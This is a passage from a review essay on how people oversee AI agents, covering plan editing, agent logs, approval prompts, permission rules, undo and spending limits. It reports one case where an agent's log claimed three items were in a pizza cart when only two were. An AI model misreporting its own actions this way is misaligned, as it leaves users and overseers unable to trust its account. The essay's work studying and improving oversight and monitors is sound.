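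Being able to edit plans also didn't make people better at judging them. In the three riskier tasks, where every original plan had a flaw, people's trust matched the plan's quality at most 27% of the time, because many trusted plans that looked plausible. Taking part in both planning and execution was also more mentally demanding. Stepping in during execution clearly helped on one task, where the assistant tended to choose the wrong itinerary. It raised the assistant's success rate from about 5% to about 23%.

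Users can also review an agent's steps afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. With the existing log, ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes produced wrong answers. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

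The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new display a success. However, twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

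The approval prompts tested by Hossain and colleagues have the best results of the designs for agents. People answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with a short description of the action, 76.7% with a full log, and 81.7% with a prompt that also stated the action's combined effect. Their confidence became more accurate as well. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of

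(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure adds 0.01 to the average when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the combined effect. As with unsafe approvals, most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and the further gain over the log was uncertain. Stating the combined effect didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

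Narrower rules remain largely untested on people. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for comparing ways to involve users in permissions. They ran six designs through three scenarios, with three "synthetic responders" answering in place of people. They found that user input could considerably strengthen privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. The test bed lets designers discard bad ideas with little effort and can include responders that tire of prompts, but it can't show how real people would interpret a rule.

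Few of the experiments with people lasted long enough to show whether an effect persists.

| Design | Understanding | Behavior | Period observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's new SSL warning | Slightly better on one question of three | Many more people turned back | More than four months |
| Dialogs that hold up the risky choice | More people noticed the key detail | Fewer unsafe choices | One session |
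| Warnings that change appearance | Students already knew the rule | Refusals declined less | Three weeks |
| Explaining a music recommender | Better | Better results from the recommender | Several days |
| Driver training | Moved toward whatever the course emphasized | Changed how long drivers kept their hands off the wheel | One drive |
| Editing an agent's plan | No better at judging plans | Repaired a bad plan, damaged good ones | One session |
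| Listing an agent's assumptions | No clear gain in accuracy | Faster, and more confident when wrong | One session |
| Stating an action's combined effect | Better than a short description | Fewer unsafe approvals | One session |

### Teach the rule, change it or limit the harm

Designers who find that users misunderstand a setting can teach them the rule, simplify the rule until people's natural guess is right, or limit the harm a wrong guess can do.

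The best argument for teaching users is that some decisions depend on things only they know. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative. She can't contribute this knowledge unless she knows when the agent will consult her. A rule she understands also helps her in situations the designer never thought of.

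But Felt and colleagues followed expert advice on writing warnings, and most people still didn't understand theirs. Understanding may not be enough either, since Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings they understand because they find them unimportant. Explaining a setting might work better after the software acts than before, since Shome and colleagues found that newcomers built their mental models mainly from outcomes. For example, a receipt could show that the assistant paid $40 without asking because the amount was under $50. This would correct Ana's belief the first time it mattered, but only after the money had been spent.

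Simplifying the rule helps even people who never read anything. If "ask" always produced a prompt, a user's first guess would be right, and she would have nothing to remember. Designers could use a prediction test to decide where to start. If most people give the same wrong answer about a scenario, designers could change the software to make that answer right.

This won't work where people's guesses differ, as they did when Apple's researchers gave participants an ambiguous request. A simple rule may also produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems make important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting people. That usually requires exceptions to the rule, and users can guess wrong about each one.

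Limiting harm protects a user even when she is wrong or not paying attention. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where an agent's data came from and can block an action without asking anyone. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0% and only slightly impaired legitimate tasks.

A rough calculation shows how much a limit can achieve. Suppose that 30% of users wrongly expect a prompt before every payment, and that each of them loses $200 a year to a payment they would have refused. Then

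expected loss per user = share who are wrong × loss = 0.30 × $200 = $60

Chrome's new text reduced wrong answers about the source of the threat by about 18%. Equally effective teaching would reduce the expected loss to about $49, and teaching that halved the number of mistaken users would reduce it to $30. If the software refused every payment above $50, the loss would be at most $15, and users would not have to learn anything. But the assistant could no longer pay the $120 deposit that its user wanted.

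Undo is a weaker limit than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* labels 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible in the draft labels. These labels are debatable, since one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 tools and agreed with the labels on only 75. The paper also reports tests of ways to recover an edited file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased anything someone else had written since. Merging the versions preserved the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Neither the labeling nor the recovery tests involved users, so it remains unclear what people expect an agent's undo button to do.

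Easy recovery could also make people careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that readily available rollbacks would give developers less incentive to build good oversight and users less incentive to monitor their agents. The burden of mistakes would shift to whoever ran the recovery system. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper does not test it.

The best approach probably depends on the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. For calendar changes, a receipt and an undo button may be enough, because a user who misunderstood the setting can learn from the result with little harm. A spending limit suits payments. Sharing an address with a stranger can't be undone, so the assistant should ask first, as most users would expect.
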